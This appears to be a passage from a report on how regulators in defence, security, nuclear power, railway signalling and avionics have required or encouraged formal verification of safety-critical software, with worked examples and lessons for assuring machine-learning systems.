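The MOD struggled to tell suppliers what would be enough. According to Jolliffe, several attempts at software guidance under 00-56 failed, while the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defense standards. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, presents one attempt to fill the gap, a "standard of best practice" for producing the required argument and evidence.

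The MOD reissued 00-55 in December 2014. Parsons (2014), in *New draft of 00-55 now available*, announced the draft with a seminar subtitled "The return of the MOD software standard?", but the reissued standard did not make proofs compulsory again. The current version dates from 2021. The MOD's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), which applies the standard to munitions and explosives, lists the standard's six objectives, which require suppliers, for instance, to define safety requirements and demonstrate that the software satisfies them. Suppliers propose an existing civil standard to follow and agree with the MOD on how much evidence to provide, and an independent body then evaluates the result.

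One objective requires suppliers to address the safety consequences of "adaptive" behavior. This seems to include a learned component that changes in use, but the objective does not specify a method. The code of practice also says that buyers and suppliers often sign contracts without first agreeing on a standard and on the depth of evidence, and that the evidence then tends to be poor or missing. With a behavioral model, they would settle part of that agreement earlier.

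### Two American security schemes

In 1983, the US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book, that ranked products in classes. The two highest classes, B3 and A1, required the same security features and differed mainly in the evidence vendors had to provide. A B3 product needed a formal statement of its security requirements, but its system specification could be informal. For A1, the vendor also had to write the specification formally and prove that it met the requirements.

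Vendors produced only a handful of A1 systems, all for government customers and nearly all under government contract. Kuhn, Chandramouli and Butler, in *Cost Effective Use of Formal Methods in Verification and Validation*, could find only one still on sale in 2002. An evaluation often took two years or more, which delayed a product's release. Buyers also seemed willing to accept B3 products where official guidance called for A1. One developer said A1 was not worth the extra cost when B3 products had the same functions. Kuhn and his colleagues do not blame a lack of tools, because the National Security Agency had paid for good ones.

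FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic modules, required less but applied to many more products. These modules are hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys, in products such as smart cards, radios and routers. At every security level, FIPS 140 required the vendor to supply a finite state model as a diagram or table. The model had to list all operational and error states, the transitions between them, the inputs that cause each transition and the outputs that result. The standard specified many of the states, including those for entering keys, running self-tests and handling errors.

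A finite state model for one of these modules might include a rule that a failed self-test moves the module from "self-test" to "error". A tester could then make the self-test fail and check whether the module enters the error state. However, the models did not have to be machine-checkable, because a hand-drawn diagram could satisfy the requirement. Kuhn and colleagues think that a well-made table would contain enough detail for software to generate tests, but the standard did not require vendors to use the table for this. In terms of the four uses, FIPS 140 required a declaration that could also support testing.

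Only Level 4, the highest, required anything close to proof. Vendors had to write a formal model of the module's security policy, give an informal proof that the functional specification matched it, and state what each software component assumed and guaranteed. Kuhn and colleagues explain this compromise with the rule of thumb that writing a formal specification takes perhaps 20 percent of the effort of formal verification but provides about 80 percent of the benefit. They acknowledge that no study has measured these proportions.

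By 2002, accredited laboratories had tested more than 250 products from over 40 vendors, and eight products had completed evaluation at Level 4. The first was an IBM security processor in 1998. Its developers verified their formal model by machine, although the standard would have accepted an informal proof. They had no government funding and wanted the rating for marketing. Two of this account's three authors worked for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote FIPS 140. The figures measure adoption, not whether products with a state model were more secure.

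The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and still requires a finite state model at every level. Private laboratories do the testing, but a program run by the U.S. and Canadian governments reviews their reports before issuing a certificate. In 2023 and 2024, vendors commonly waited more than a year for a certificate.

Kuhn and colleagues also estimated what formal methods add to the cost of a project. They assumed that design and coding make up 50 percent of the cost of ordinary development, writing tests 30 percent and running them 20 percent. A formal specification adds 10 percent and formal verification another 10, bringing the total to 120 percent. If generating tests automatically from the specification halves the cost of writing them, the total is 105 percent with verification and 95 percent without. These figures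 are assumptions rather than measurements, but they show how a formal model could save more on testing than it costs, even without a proof.

### Verification after the code was written

Sizewell B was the first British nuclear reactor with a programmable primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The American company Westinghouse had developed the system's roughly 100,000 lines of code without a formal specification. The UK's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate then decided that the software needed formal verification.

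To check the code for a British nuclear plant, engineers had to translate two prose specifications into mathematics by hand and write a program to convert the code into a form that their analysis tool, MALPAS, could read. Jones and Thomas report that this partial verification lasted from January 1989 until 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, or about £70 per line of code. A review for the plant's owner, Nuclear Electric, attributed the cost largely to the manual translation and concluded that developers should plan for such checks during design.

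Late verification also weakened the evidence, because the engineers had to derive the specifications for individual components from the code itself. A specification derived this way can reproduce the programmer's mistake, and the proof will then not detect it. The regulator did not have to rely on software alone. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard, the plant also had a non-computerized system that protected against the more likely faults.

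Software controlled the emergency shutdown systems at the Darlington plant in Ontario, and Canada's nuclear regulator was not willing to license the finished software on the evidence first offered. Engineers then wrote the requirements as mathematical tables, in a style developed by the computer scientist David Parnas. They derived a second set of tables from the code and showed by hand that the two sets agreed. The regulator accepted the software for the plant's start-up but wanted a redesign that would be easier to check and maintain.

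*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) includes Darlington among its cases. King and colleagues also regard the tables as a success there, but they thought them less suitable for SHOLIS, which had to store earlier sensor readings. This difference illustrates why a law should not name a single modeling language.

### Resistance to compulsory methods in civil industry

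IEC 61508 is the international standard for the functional safety of programmable electronic systems, and many industries base their own standards on it. For a SIL 4 function in continuous operation, it allows a probability of dangerous failure of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours (about 11,400 years).

Testing cannot demonstrate such a low rate. Penny and colleagues put the limit of convincing test evidence at about 100,000 hours between failures, a thousandth of what is required. IEC 61508 nevertheless only recommends formal methods for SIL 4 software. Jones and Thomas report that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory, but do not record the companies' reasons. Even mandatory formal methods would not have fully demonstrated the required rate, because a proof about software does not establish how often the hardware or sensors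 fail.

The MOD now prefers IEC 61508 over the other civil standards that a supplier may adopt under 00-55. A British defense supplier can therefore write SIL 4 software without the formal proof that the 1991 standard would have required.

In air traffic control, formal methods met resistance for a different reason. The UK provider, National Air Traffic Services (NATS), had good experience with them. Praxis had built it an information system from a formal specification, and the system failed so rarely that NATS later asked for its staff to be retrained in restarting it. When NATS was considering a new system called iFACTS, someone at a meeting objected to giving the Civil Aviation Authority formal proofs as evidence of safety, because the authority might then always expect evidence that strong. Thomas, who was at the meeting, is the only source for this story.

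NATS awarded the contract anyway, and the supplier delivered the system using Z and SPARK. The objection is still a valid criticism of goal-based regulation, because a firm that volunteers strong evidence may raise the standard for its own future products while its competitors continue to submit less. A mandate would remove that deterrent by placing the same burden on every firm.

### Why some mandates lasted

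Four factors could explain the different results: the scope of the rule, when the formal work was done, the reward for compliance and the capacity of evaluators.

| Mandate | Products covered | Start of formal work | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00-55 | All safety-critical defense software | Before coding, in SHOLIS | A separate team at the supplier, in SHOLIS | Obsolete in 2005 |
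| Orange Book, class A1 | Secure computer systems | During design | Government evaluators | A handful of products |
| FIPS 140 | Cryptographic modules | Vendor's choice | Accredited laboratories | Over 250 products by 2002 |
| Sizewell B | One reactor protection system | After coding | A project of over 80 people | Finished in 1993 for £7 million |

Narrow scope helped FIPS 140. Cryptographic modules share many functions, so NIST could specify the states a model had to contain. The MOD could not have done this for all safety-critical defense software. But scope does not explain why so few vendors sought an A1 rating, since the Orange Book also covered a fairly specific kind of product.

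The amount of formal work that a rule demanded explains more. B3 and A1 offered the same security features, so a vendor that chose A1 was paying almost entirely for proof, and most declined. Under FIPS 140, every vendor drew a state model, but only a few percent of products reached Level 4, which required a formal security policy. Level 4 also had stricter hardware requirements, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the first. Together, the two schemes suggest that many firms will supply a modest model if they need a certificate, but few will choose proof when a lower grade satisfies their customers.

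The timing of verification had a large effect on the labor required. The SHOLIS team took 19 person-years to specify, write, prove and test a complete system, whereas the Sizewell B project employed more than 80 people at its peak to verify existing code. Sizewell B had several times as much code, which accounts for part of the difference, but the owner's review supports timing as another cause. An assessor of a learning system is in much the same position as the engineers at Sizewell B, because training produces a network without anyone designing it from a specification. A company can avoid part of the problem by writing its behavioral model before training. If it instead derives the model from what the trained network does, it may record the network's mistakes as requirements.

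Commercial incentives help to explain the IBM processor and the scarcity of A1 products. Good results alone did not create demand. The National Security Agency could not find any faults in Tokeneer, an experimental access-control system that Praxis built for it, but Jones and Thomas say that this led neither to sales of the SPARK tools nor to further projects for the agency. Vendors had a stronger incentive to meet FIPS 140, because US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography.

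Formal specifications did give Praxis one commercial advantage. It could offer to fix defects for free because the specification made it possible to tell an error from a change of mind, which the customer had to pay for. A behavioral model could help make the same distinction in contracts for AI systems, whether or not a regulator saw it.

00-55 ended even though the MOD, as the customer, could refuse to buy software that lacked proofs, which is about as strong an incentive as a regulator can create. The available accounts describe a change in regulatory philosophy, from prescribed methods to safety cases, and a need for more flexibility with off-the-shelf components. They do not say that the proofs failed. 00-55 is therefore good evidence that a broad mandate is hard to sustain when buyers want ready-made parts, but weak evidence that compulsory proof does not work. Companies that build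 products on general-purpose AI models are in a similar position, because they buy a large component whose inner workings they cannot specify, and cheaper, AI-written proofs do not solve that problem.

Under the Orange Book, government staff could not keep up with submissions. FIPS 140, the successful scheme, used accredited private laboratories, whose number doubled from three to six between 1995 and 2002, but even there the government's final review later became a bottleneck. The EU's notified bodies could do the laboratories' job if they hired people who can read formal models. For most applications on the AI Act's Annex III list, however, providers assess their own systems. If these providers had to supply behavioral models, they would check the models themselves, as Praxis checked its own proofs for SHOLIS, but few of them would have Praxis's expertise.

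## Railway signaling, where formal models are routine

Formal methods became more established in railway signaling than in British defense software, although Europe's railway standards allow suppliers to use other methods. Much of the evidence comes from railway operators and researchers who favor formal methods, but railway signaling still has the longest industrial record of checking software against explicit rules about behavior.

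### Two routes and one set of points

An interlocking is the logic that stops signals from giving two trains conflicting routes. Before it lets a train proceed, it locks every set of points (movable rails that direct trains onto one track or another) along the route. It releases them once the train has passed.

In a simple example of a junction, route A runs straight over a set of points and route B branches off there. Each route is free, waiting (a signaller has asked for it) or set (the points are locked in position and the signal shows "proceed"). With three conditions per route, the junction has nine possible states. The safety rule is that A and B are never both set.

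Suppose that a programmer writes the following logic:

- When a signaller asks for a free route, it becomes waiting, provided that the other route is not set.
- A waiting route becomes set.
- A set route becomes free when its train has passed.

This looks safe because the program checks for a conflict before it accepts a request. A model checker is software that tests the rule in every state a model can reach. It starts with both routes free, then checks the states reachable in one step, then those reachable in two, and so on.

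| Steps from the start | New states reached (route A, route B) |
|---|---|
| 0 | free, free |
| 1 | waiting, free; free, waiting |
| 2 | set, free; free, set; waiting, waiting |
| 3 | set, waiting; waiting, set |
| 4 | set, set |

The last state breaks the rule, and the model checker reports the sequence that led to it: a signaller requests route A, a signaller requests route B, the program sets A, and the program sets B. The program checks for a conflict when it accepts a request, but not when it sets the route. A tester who always waited for the first route to be set before requesting the second would never see the fault.

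The programmer can fix the design by changing the second line so that a waiting route becomes set only if the other route is not set. The model checker then reaches eight states, none of which breaks the rule. It has covered every possible sequence of events, however long, so the result is a proof about the model. The proof assumes the real points stay where the interlocking locked them.

The number of states grows quickly with the number of routes, and twenty routes with three conditions each have about 3.5 billion combinations. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that early model checkers could handle only small railway networks. Engineers now split large networks into parts, leave out equipment that cannot affect a given rule, or use induction. An inductive proof avoids listing the states by showing that the rule holds at the start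 and that no single step can break it. In the corrected design, only setting a route could break the rule, and the program sets a route only when the other route is not set.

Signaling engineers rarely have to write the formulas themselves. They describe the track layout and fill in an interlocking table, which lists the conditions for each route. Software then generates the model and the rules.

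### What the European standards require

EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), succeeded EN 50128, which first appeared in 2001. Conflicting national standards were due for withdrawal by 30 October 2026. EN 50716 rates each technique at each safety integrity level. Suppliers must use mandatory techniques, but they may replace a highly recommended one if they explain the alternative in writing. A "recommended" rating is weaker advice. Suppliers must also justify any use of a technique rated "not recommended".

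| Technique in EN 50716 | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 | Accepted alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods for modeling | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | State machines, truth tables, various diagrams |
| Formal proof of software components | Recommended | Highly recommended | Static analysis (examining code without running it); testing is needed either way at SIL 3 and 4 |
| Formal proof of configuration data | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Tests, checklists and reviews or inspections |
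| Testing of the complete software | Highly recommended | Mandatory | None at SIL 3 and 4 |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | Not recommended | Not recommended | Does not apply |

A supplier can therefore deliver SIL 4 software without any formal proof, but it must test the software. If the supplier chooses a combination of techniques that the standard approves, the assessor must accept that choice and may question only whether the supplier applied the techniques correctly.

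The older standard, EN 50128, also let suppliers use processes based entirely on tests, although it highly recommended formal methods at SIL 3 and 4, according to Bonvoisin's *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2016). Bonvoisin headed the railway safety and reliability division of RATP, the Paris transport operator. Ter Beek and colleagues call formal methods "mandatory" under EN 50128 and write that EN 50716 strongly recommends formal proof at every SIL. The second claim does not match the ratings in EN 50716, which highly recommends formal proof of software only at SIL 3 and 4.

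### The Paris Metro and line 14

RATP became interested in formal proof after tests failed to find dangerous errors. In the late 1980s it was introducing SACEM, its first software-based train control system. On-site trials revealed unsafe behavior after the suppliers had finished validating the software. Experts then checked the software by formal proof, largely by hand, and found safety faults that the test campaigns had missed. Bonvoisin reports no unsafe behavior in 26 years of operation since then.

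In 1995 RATP required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use the B method for the train protection software of line 14, a new driverless metro line. With the B method, engineers first write an abstract specification of what the software must do. They then add detail in stages until a tool can translate it into ordinary code. At each stage, they must prove that the new version still meets the specification set by the previous one.

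The line 14 model had over 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 proof obligations, about three times as many as the British SHOLIS project. Engineers had to prove 8.1 percent of them by hand, or about 2,250, and software proved the rest automatically. The developers did no unit testing of the safety-critical components, but they still tested how the parts worked together and how the whole system behaved.

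Line 14 opened in 1998, and by 2016 its software had "never needed any modification", according to Bonvoisin. This record is remarkable, but the software could still have had defects, since an operator might leave a harmless one alone. RATP had also paid to develop the B tools, so it had reason to publicize their success. The suppliers kept using the method on other lines. For the airport shuttle at Roissy, they wrote a larger model of 183,000 lines and had to prove only 3.3 percent of its 43,610 obligations by hand.

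### Demanding proof in a contract

RATP could not simply repeat the demand, because by the early 2000s only two signaling suppliers used the B method and European procurement rules required fair competition. RATP therefore asked in its tender documents for proof by the B method or by another method that the bidder could show had "an equivalent proving capacity". Tutorial slides by RATP (2019) report that this clause also had to be removed. The Paris case shows that a buyer can demand proof by contract, but that competition law can limit the demand. A regulator that sets the same rule for every supplier would not favor one bidder in the same way, though a rule naming a single method could still favor the firms that already use it.

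RATP then gave two suppliers, Ansaldo and Thales, a proof toolkit that could check software they had developed in their usual way. From 2010 it also ran its own checks, using a method called PERF. A program translates the supplier's finished software into a formal model, and engineers add the safety requirements and assumptions about the environment. A proof engine then either proves the requirements or returns a counterexample.

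Every time RATP used PERF, it found unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed, in time to have them fixed before the line opened. This is stronger evidence than the line 14 record because PERF and the supplier's validation examined the same software. Bonvoisin does not say how many bugs there were or how serious they were.

PERF also suggests that checking finished code can take less work than it did for the Sizewell B reactor. According to Bonvoisin, PERF costs about as much as conventional assessment for a first assessment and much less when the software changes. Replacing validation tests with proof cut RATP's overall validation work by roughly a quarter. RATP also avoided a weakness of the SHOLIS project, whose customer never inspected the supplier's proofs.

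According to slides for Bonvoisin's *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017), RATP tried the B method for interlockings but found the language too far from signaling engineers' usual skills, and no supplier was building computerized interlockings with it. RATP turned to model checking instead.

### How widely the industry uses formal methods

No survey gives the share of railway software that suppliers formally verify. In their history, ter Beek and colleagues report that RATP, SNCF (the French national railway), Alstom and Siemens routinely use model checking for interlockings. Alstom's Urbalis 400 train control system, developed partly with the B method, runs on more than 100 lines. Formal checks of configuration data have become standard practice in projects worldwide. One of the history's six authors works for CLEARSY, which sells such checks.

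Research on formal methods in railways is plentiful but does not measure adoption. A mapping study by Ferrari and ter Beek found 328 papers from 1989 to 2020. About half used model checking, and about two-fifths concerned interlockings. A European research project, X2RAIL-2, surveyed the signaling industry and found that companies expected formal methods to improve safety and lower costs. The main obstacle was the time needed to learn them.

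There is little evidence on cost. In a 2020 survey of 130 formal-methods experts, 58.5 percent thought that the methods paid off in the medium and long term, and only 2.3 percent saw no return, but the respondents had made careers in the subject. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one full cost-benefit analysis for railways. It put the benefits at five times the costs, and the largest benefit was time saved for passengers. They also found no published account of a railway project that had failed to make formal methods work. They suspect that such failures happened, because companies dropped some pilot projects without explanation.

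### The Cambrian line failure

Approval under the railway standards did not prevent a serious failure on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in October 2017. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) describes the failure in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

Trains on the line receive their permission to move and their speed limits by radio from a control computer, rather than from trackside signals. At the time, seven temporary speed restrictions gave people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train. Signallers entered these restrictions at a terminal, and a server passed them to the control computer, which kept them in memory that a restart would erase.

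On the evening of 19 October the control computer detected a conflict over a train's permission to move and restarted, as it was designed to do for safety. The server should then have reloaded the speed restrictions, but the part of its program that did this had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The same part updated the signallers' display, so the display kept showing the old restrictions as active. The signallers saw that it matched their printed list and reopened the line. The next morning four trains ran without the restrictions, and one approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

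The supplier had counted on the signallers' check to reach the required level of safety, but its design documents did not clearly define how the display would receive correct data. Network Rail, which owns the line, and an independent safety assessor reviewed the documents without noticing the gap. Much of the safety case came from a French high-speed project that was still in development. That project later switched to memory that keeps its contents through a restart, which happened to remove the weakness. Neither reviewer knew about the change.

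A formal model could have caught the fault, but only if it covered the server and the display as well as the control computer. It would have needed a rule that signallers can reopen the line only when the control computer holds every restriction they have entered. It would also have had to allow the server's program to fail, though the engineers would not have needed to foresee the corrupted database. A model checker would then have found a short sequence that breaks the rule: the program fails, a restart erases the restrictions, the display keeps the old ones, and the signallers reopen the line.

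Other models would not have revealed the failure. A proof about the control computer alone could have succeeded, since that computer could only send the restrictions it held. A model that assumed the display was always accurate would have satisfied the rule and given false assurance. The display and the upload depended on the same failed program, much as the insulin pump's monitor and controller depend on the same sensor. Writing the model might still have helped, because someone would have had to ask where the display got its data.

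In December 2019, a high-speed train in France crossed a set of points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, although the limit there was 100. The signaling system was displaying a maximum of 170 because of an error in its configuration data, which verification had missed. A simpler rule would have covered this case, since a program can compare the permitted speed with the limit at every set of points if it has a correct list of limits. Siemens tried this kind of check on deliberately corrupted data in which its engineers expected three errors. The tool found four, including a real one that manual review had missed.

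### Why the method suits railways

Behavioral models are unusually practical in signaling, partly because most of the important facts are discrete. A route is set or not, points lie one way or the other, and a section of track is occupied or clear. The rules are also stable. Engineers had been building mechanical interlockings since 1843, more than a century before the first computerized ones in 1978, so they knew what the logic had to prevent before they wrote any software. The same rules apply at many stations, with different data for each layout.

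A railway also has a fairly safe fallback, which is to stop the trains, so a designer who is unsure about a situation can make the system do that. An insulin pump has no equally safe fallback. Even on a railway, stopping is only as safe as the restart that follows, as the Cambrian failure showed.

Newer systems may locate trains by satellite, which makes safety harder to prove because the positions have a statistical margin of error. Ter Beek and colleagues explain that engineers then have to estimate the probability of a dangerous event instead of proving that it cannot happen. They also report that engineers working on Alstom's Urbalis 400 used the B method to prove that its software matched the specification, but could not use it to prove that the specified algorithm kept trains apart. They needed a second model to relate the positions calculated by the software to the trains' actual positions.

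### Learned components and driverless trains

The "not recommended" rating for machine learning in EN 50716 strongly discourages its use but does not ban it. For software below SIL 1, the standard neither recommends nor discourages machine learning.

An annex gives the reasons. Railway engineers normally trace each requirement through the design to a piece of code, and training breaks that chain. CENELEC lists four problems that it was not confident existing methods or those in development could solve: ensuring that the training data are complete enough, verifying software whose structure nobody can analyze, confirming that the software has learned the right function, and protecting it from small changes in input that cause large errors. The annex also says that machine learning is valuable where truth tables and Boolean logic cannot fully express the requirements. Developers therefore tend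 to want a learned component for the tasks where a complete behavioral model is hardest to write.

Driverless metros show that automation does not always need learning. They typically run on closed tracks, often with platform doors that keep people away from the trains, and line 14's protection software was developed from a hand-written specification. Their design also separates the driving function, which chooses the speed and stopping point, from the protection function, which enforces the speed limit and brakes if necessary. In principle, a developer could use machine learning for the driving function and keep a formally verified protection function to control the brakes, which would be a form of run-time checking.

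That arrangement would not be enough on an open line, where a driverless train might have to recognize a person or a fallen tree. The protection function enforces routes and speed limits but does not detect obstacles on the track, so safety would partly depend on the learned component. Engineers from SNCF worked with aerospace and car companies on how to approve such components. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) limits its analysis to systems that finish learning before they enter service, as a reasonable first step toward certification. The main challenges it lists include "specifiability" and "verifiability", which an interlocking has and a camera-based obstacle detector largely lacks.

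Railway companies are adopting AI more readily as an engineering tool. Prover Technology, which sells verification software, is working on using AI to guide proof searches and help draft formal requirements. Ter Beek and colleagues do not expect language models to become part of safety-critical railway components, because the models' behavior is too hard to predict. They want formal tools to check what the models write, and people to remain responsible for the result.

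## Avionics, where formal proof is optional evidence

Since late 2011, aviation's software standard, DO-178C, has allowed a manufacturer that proves a property to skip some of the tests for it, so spending on proof can replace some spending on testing. A railway supplier must still test all of its most critical software, even after proving it correct.

### How DO-178C grades software

US and European regulators accept DO-178C as a way to show that software on civil aircraft meets their rules. Engineers work out the worst effect that a software failure could contribute to. That effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the manufacturer must meet.

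| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Major, with possible injuries or a much higher crew workload | 62 | Each statement |
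| D | Minor, with a slightly higher crew workload | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose the software must warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers break this high-level requirement down into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, because code that serves no requirement might do something nobody intended.

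Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests ran. For a warning that sounds when the aircraft is low with its landing gear up, a single test that sets it off might be enough at level C. Level B adds a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A needs three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. Together they show that altitude and gear position each affect whether the warning sounds.

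*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that some projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. It also reports that nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements since DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, appeared in 1992. Manufacturers achieved that record mainly with tests and reviews, which weakens the case for compulsory proof. However, the record leaves out accidents caused by wrong requirements, and according to the paper, that is where errors in systems already in service tend to originate.

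### What proof may replace

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an alternative that a manufacturer could try to justify to its regulator. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, now sets out the conditions under which formal analysis can count in place of some tests. Joyce (2011), a member of the group that drafted the supplement, explains in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that it applies only when a manufacturer wants to make that substitution.

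An engineer could write a contract for the function that decides when to give the landing-gear warning. The contract might assume an altitude reading between −1,000 and 60,000 feet and require a warning exactly when the reading is below 500 feet and the gear is up. A proof that the function meets this contract covers every reading in that range, including those no tester would have tried. It doesn't cover readings outside the range or show that a reading within it is accurate. DO-333 therefore requires the manufacturer to identify and justify such assumptions.

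The manufacturer must also justify that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property may be false. Some useful bug-finding tools do not meet this condition and were not designed to.

Finally, the formal model must be conservative, so that anything true of the model is also true of the software or requirement it represents. In Joyce's example, input x turns a power switch on, z turns it off, and y can also turn it on. An engineer who left y out of the model could "prove" that the power stays off after z until the next x, which is false. A conservative model could omit y if it allowed the power to come on at any moment. Joyce thought it unclear what evidence would convince a regulator that a method was sound or a model conservative.

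Measuring which code the tests exercised makes no sense when there are no tests. DO-333 replaces that measurement with four checks:

- The manufacturer has proved each requirement and justified each assumption.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- No output depends on data that the design did not intend it to use.
- A review finds no code without a requirement. Formal analysis cannot replace this review, because practical tools would miss some of that code.

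These checks can still miss a requirement that nobody thought of, such as silencing the gear warning when a seaplane lands on water.

A manufacturer that uses proof as widely as it can must still do some testing. Most proofs concern the source code, but the aircraft runs a compiled version, so the manufacturer must show that the proved properties still hold in that version. It must also test the software on the real hardware. Joyce adds that the drafting group saw no practical way to combine proof and tests when measuring coverage of a single component. A manufacturer that proves only some of a component's requirements may therefore have to do almost as much testing as it would without proof.

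### Savings at Airbus and Dassault

Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proofs for critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. During detailed design, an engineer writes a contract for each function. Another step produces the C code, and a proof tool checks it against the contract. Airbus started this work before DO-333 existed and had to persuade regulators to accept the proofs, which Joyce says was apparently not easy.

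Moy and Ledinot report that the proofs take less effort overall than unit tests did, mainly because engineers can rerun them when the software changes. They do not quantify the difference. Airbus still tests how the parts work together, because it writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language.

Dassault's figures are more specific but come from a trial. Its engineers wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not push the flight-control software of Falcon business jets outside the limits its designers had assumed. The software units averaged about 50,000 lines, with a few hundred such limits. One analysis tool calculated the range of values each variable could take, which proved that about 85 percent of the limits held. A second tool proved the rest.

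An expert spent about one person-month setting up the analysis. Checking by hand had taken about as long but had to be repeated for every release, so the tools saved nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. Over ten releases, they would save about nine person-months, provided that no major change to the algorithms forced the expert to redo the setup. The proofs replaced human analysis, so the trial does not show how much testing a proof can save. Employees of Airbus, Dassault and a company that sells proof tools helped write the article.

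### Checking a collision-avoidance system

Formal models can also find faults during development, whether or not they replace any tests. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed the one on today's airliners. It tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Developers computed a large table of scores for possible encounters instead of writing the advice rule by rule. The scores include heavy penalties for near collisions and smaller ones for unnecessary alerts.

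In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out when the system's advice to pilots is safe. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In their model, the pilot follows the advice after a delay, and the other aircraft holds its course and speed.

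A simple case shows how to derive a safe region. Two aircraft fly level at the same altitude, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Suppose that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft needs about 3 seconds to reach the required climb rate, which costs it 39 feet compared with an instant change. Once it is climbing steadily, its gain in height T seconds after the advice is:

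25 × (T − 5) − 39 feet

The gain reaches 100 feet when T is about 10.6. If the aircraft approach each other at 800 feet per second, they cover about 8,450 feet in that time and must still be 500 feet apart at the end. The advice is therefore safe only if the system gives it when the aircraft are at least about 9,000 feet apart.

Jeannin and colleagues derived general formulas of this kind for different distances, altitudes, speeds and advisories. They proved that if an advisory is given inside its safe region and the pilot follows it, the aircraft avoids a near collision. The proof used a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They then compared the safe regions with the advice in the actual table.

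The comparison produced counterexamples, encounters in which a pilot could follow the advice exactly and still have a near collision in the model. Some would not have been dangerous in flight, because ACAS X can change its advice as an encounter develops. A later version of the model includes such changes. The proof also assumes that positions and speeds are known exactly, but the real system has to estimate them.

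The researchers proved that the regions were safe, but not that ACAS X was. They used their behavioral model to test the table and found problems in behavior that nobody had written by hand. This worked because a few equations can describe a near collision. Other researchers trained neural networks to replace the table in ACAS Xu, the version for drones, and those networks became a common test case for verification tools.

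### Why tracing fails for a trained network

According to the railway standard, training breaks the traceability from requirements to code. For example, an engineer can trace the requirement "find the runway" to a network that finds runways in camera images, but only to the network as a whole, because no line of its code refers to runways.

Coverage measurements also lose their value as evidence of safety when applied to neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. A manufacturer could meet the coverage objective with one photograph of a runway and learn almost nothing about how the network handles fog.

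### What regulators accept instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence about the data, the training and the finished network. It calls this "learning assurance". The applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the data represent them, and measures performance on separate test data. The applicant must also estimate how far performance could fall on new inputs and show that small disturbances do not cause large errors. For the runway detector, the central requirement might be a maximum rate of missed runways in daylight with at least 5 kilometers of visibility.

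EASA (2026) told aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that a learned system's behavior may be difficult to describe fully by breaking down requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is exploring formal analysis of networks and run-time monitors as possible ways to meet its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools or methods an applicant should use.

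EASA's AI rules are still in draft. Aviation is in Section B of Annex I to the EU AI Act, so the Act's requirements have to be applied to aircraft through aviation law. EASA published its first proposal for this in November 2025. The proposal covers AI that assists or works with people, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it leaves reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI for later. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

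EASA released draft technical guidance in June 2026. According to its announcement, the draft adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be absent. For now, the agency plans to accept only networks that finish learning before they enter service, and none at level A or B.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. It says assuring the safety of machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance" (FAA's *Technical Discipline* page), but it keeps existing methods where they still work. In the best-documented case, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes with a small neural network. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could show compliance.

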